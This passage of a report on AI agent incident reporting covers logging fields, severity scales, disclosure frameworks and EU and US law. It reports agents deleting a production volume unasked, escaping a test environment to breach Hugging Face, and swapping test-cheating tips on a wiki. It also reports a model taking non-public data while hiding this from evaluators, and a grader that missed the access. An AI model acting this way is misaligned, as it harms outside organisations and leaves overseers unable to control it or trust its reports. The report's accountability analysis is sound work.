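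Both lists are expert proposals, and neither paper tests whether investigators who have these records find more causes. Neither list is specific to speech or pictures. A company could reasonably store a transcript of a voice agent's reply under "responses received", but a transcript wouldn't have shown GPT-4o imitating its user's voice. The record for a speech or picture tool has to include the audio or picture itself.

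### When the report is itself a leak

A complete log may contain the user's messages, files, passwords and recorded voice. European data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but an investigator can't know in advance which details will matter. Pustozerova and colleagues leave this conflict largely unresolved. If the incident involves a sexualised picture of a real person, even keeping the evidence extends the harm, so only a few people should have access to it.

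Their own list includes the authentication tokens that the agent used, which shows how easily a report could leak a secret. Anyone who copied a token from a report could use it until the owner cancelled it. Recording an identifier for the token and what it gave access to would be safer and usually just as informative.

Attackers could also exploit a duty to report. Pustozerova and colleagues describe someone who attacks a company only to make it disclose confidential information in its report. Publishing totals instead of individual reports helps, but an attacker can get around this. If a regulator publishes figures only for groups of ten incidents and the attacker filed nine of them, the attacker can subtract those nine to work out the tenth.

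Pustozerova and colleagues favour different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and for courts. They would replace free text with categories broad enough that no company can be identified. This protects secrets but makes incidents somewhat harder to learn from. For example, "destructive command with excessive permissions" would describe the PocketOS deletion accurately but leave out that the interface skipped the 48-hour delay, the detail that let Railway fix the problem.

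Fear of exposure can also stop people from reporting at all. European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects people who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, though an agent incident may be harder to anonymise when only a few companies make the leading models.

### The PocketOS deletion, field by field

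The accounts by PocketOS's founder and by Railway make it one of the better-documented agent failures. They still leave much of both lists blank:

| Field | In the public accounts | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor's exact version and settings |
| Task | A routine job in a test environment | The full series of prompts |
| Autonomy | The agent deleted the volume without being asked | Which approvals Cursor could have required, and whether someone had turned them off |
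| Reasoning | An explanation the agent gave afterwards | The reasoning it wrote before the call |
| Tool use | The deletion request | The earlier calls and their complete results |
| Identity | A Railway token with access to the whole account | Who created the token, and for what purpose |
| Memory | Nothing | Whether saved notes influenced the agent |
| Tool state | The volume held live data, which Railway later recovered | What the agent could see about the volume before deleting it |

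The contextual factors are fairly clear, since the token was too powerful and the deletion took effect immediately. The agent's error is much harder to identify. If it never checked what the volume contained, it made a bad decision by acting on a guess. If it checked and the result showed "production", it misunderstood or overlooked the answer. If Railway's interface returned only an ID number, the agent could not have learned what the volume contained from that call, and a clearer result might have prevented the deletion.

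The records needed to settle this are probably spread across several companies. Cursor's developer would have the scaffold's logs, Railway would have the requests it received, and PocketOS would have the user's side of the conversation. Investigators would need to match these records by time and session, which is why Ezell and colleagues want companies to store timestamps and session identifiers with every log.

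### Severity scales measure different things

People who agree on what happened can still disagree about how serious it was, because the common scales answer different questions.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI weaknesses. It builds on the standard score for ordinary software flaws and accounts for features such as an agent's autonomy, tools and memory. The score measures how dangerous a weakness could be, so it can be high for a flaw that nobody has exploited, and the number of victims doesn't affect it.

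Company scales such as Meta's mainly help staff decide how urgently to respond. The SEV1 rating for the wrong advice on Meta's internal forum reflects the data exposure and the response it needed. The rating would presumably have been the same if a person had given the advice, so it indicates little about how badly the agent behaved. METR's scores for overreach and deception measure an agent's conduct.

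OpenAI uses "critical" in more than one sense. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the word refers to a threshold for a model's capabilities. A model under development that reaches this threshold needs extra safeguards even if it has never harmed anyone.

OpenAI's public incident page uses the word to rate events. Financiarul, a Romanian business news site, reports that two of four cases published in mid-October 2026 had this rating. In one, a model that was supposed to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It kept its access even after the changes were reversed, and didn't tell its evaluators what it had done. In the other, a model got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

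Both critical cases involved data that an outside organisation had tried to protect. The test-network wallet also belonged to an outsider, but that case was not rated critical, perhaps because the tokens had no market value. The rating therefore seems to depend on whose systems the agent entered and what it took, although two cases are too few to confirm this.

A report should name the scale it uses and give separate ratings for the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred and the agent's conduct. The PocketOS deletion could score high for damage and low for deception, while an agent that hides a harmless shortcut would score the opposite, and a single rating would obscure that difference.

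### Disclosure after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it treated the breach as a security incident and announced it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents' first suspicious actions came at least a week before the announcement, so "the next day" presumably means the day after OpenAI realised what had happened.

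OpenAI published its own technical report and brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a review on terms OpenAI set. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers had a few days at OpenAI's offices and examined roughly the week of the breach. Their review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week.

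David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. Their findings can still be right, and a limited outside review is better evidence than a company's report alone. But the lack of a finding isn't reassuring when the reviewers had no chance to look.

METR wants deeper inquiries into the worst incidents, led or at least closely reviewed by independent researchers. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes address the cause. This second set of questions concerns what Ezell and colleagues call system factors.

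The researchers can't answer those training questions from logs of the incident. They would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

### The wiki incident

Before the breach, other OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site about programming, to exchange answers and tips for cheating on their tests. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed about 17,000 posts from the wiki's edit history. A moderator had noticed the posts in June and begun deleting them, and the agents responded by setting up backup pages.

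Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on June 21, and the posts stopped the next day. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The public learned about the incident in early September, when the researchers and Reuters published reports. OpenAI then confirmed its role.

OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intend) as a research question. It therefore described such cases in research papers and the safety documents for new models, while it handled the Hugging Face breach through its process for security incidents. This distinction makes some sense inside a company, because different teams fix these problems, but it made no difference to the moderator deleting thousands of unwanted posts. A better test for disclosure is whether the agent affected anyone outside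 the company.

### OpenAI's incident page

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosure together with its first six reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases from training and testing as well as from use. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected an outsider and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

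| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed date |

The most serious cases have no deadline. According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track. Such cases take longer to investigate, and OpenAI may need to warn the affected organisations first. But a company could still publish a short notice early, as METR suggests.

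The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* reports that OpenAI describes its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc" and now intends to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. This gets information out sooner, but the reports may not identify a cause. They would be more useful if OpenAI updated them after its investigations.

By mid-October, the page listed 19 incidents, from January to October 6. Most had happened in May or June. OpenAI had discovered three of the four newest cases only in August or September, and publication targets don't shorten delays in discovery. In the hospital-data case, another model graded the agent's answers, mainly for correctness, and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access.

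The number of reports OpenAI has published doesn't measure how often its agents misbehave. OpenAI warns against using the reports that way, and IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* adds that the first six were not a complete account of known cases.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit refers to at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia, and alleges that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, mostly without telling the public. OpenAI rejects the claim that it systematically neglected safety and says that all large developers face such risks. The suit's figure and the earlier count of 19 have different dates and may count events differently, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 61 cases. Outsiders need a common definition of an incident before they compare totals.

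OpenAI has also given four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, what it calls "deep access" to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this can include training data, source code and conversations with staff. That is close to the access METR asked for. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. The first projects examine models and safeguards in general, so they don't replace an inquiry into a particular incident.

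### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for keeping logs and for reporting incidents. Articles 12, 19 and 26 require high-risk systems to log events throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually.

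These logging duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, has applied since August 2, 2026. A provider could have to explain an incident before the law requires it to keep the logs, although it is unclear how much providers must do under Article 73 while the other high-risk rules are postponed.

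Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier (the most advanced) models.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
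| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days, or 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours |

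OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's risk assessments draw on investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents", which are the European and Californian terms respectively. An event can meet one definition without meeting the other, so a company that operates in both places has to check incidents against both.

### Must a company report an unapproved call that harmed nobody?

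An agent that follows an injected instruction usually doesn't trigger Article 73, which applies only when one of the listed harms results. Pustozerova and colleagues note that most of the known weaknesses in agents therefore fall outside it. A call that somebody stops before it causes harm also falls outside it.

The code of practice goes somewhat further, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody has yet been hurt. An agent that breaks into another company's servers could meet that condition. The wiki posts are harder to classify, since anyone could edit the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that they don't fit the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report.

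California's law has one reporting trigger that requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that hides an unapproved purchase would meet the deception condition but would hardly show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident.

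An unapproved call can harm someone and still fall outside all of these rules. A car rental company's database isn't obviously a high-risk use under the AI Act, and losing it for a few days is far from the deaths and injuries in California's definition. A stranger received Robb's address, which might concern a privacy regulator but is well below the thresholds for AI incidents.

The British government is considering adding compulsory incident reporting to a cybersecurity bill, according to Financiarul. A duty that covered only completed harm would leave out near misses, including harmful tool calls that a person or monitor refused, which incident catalogues seldom record. A rule modelled on aviation could also require short, anonymised reports of near misses.
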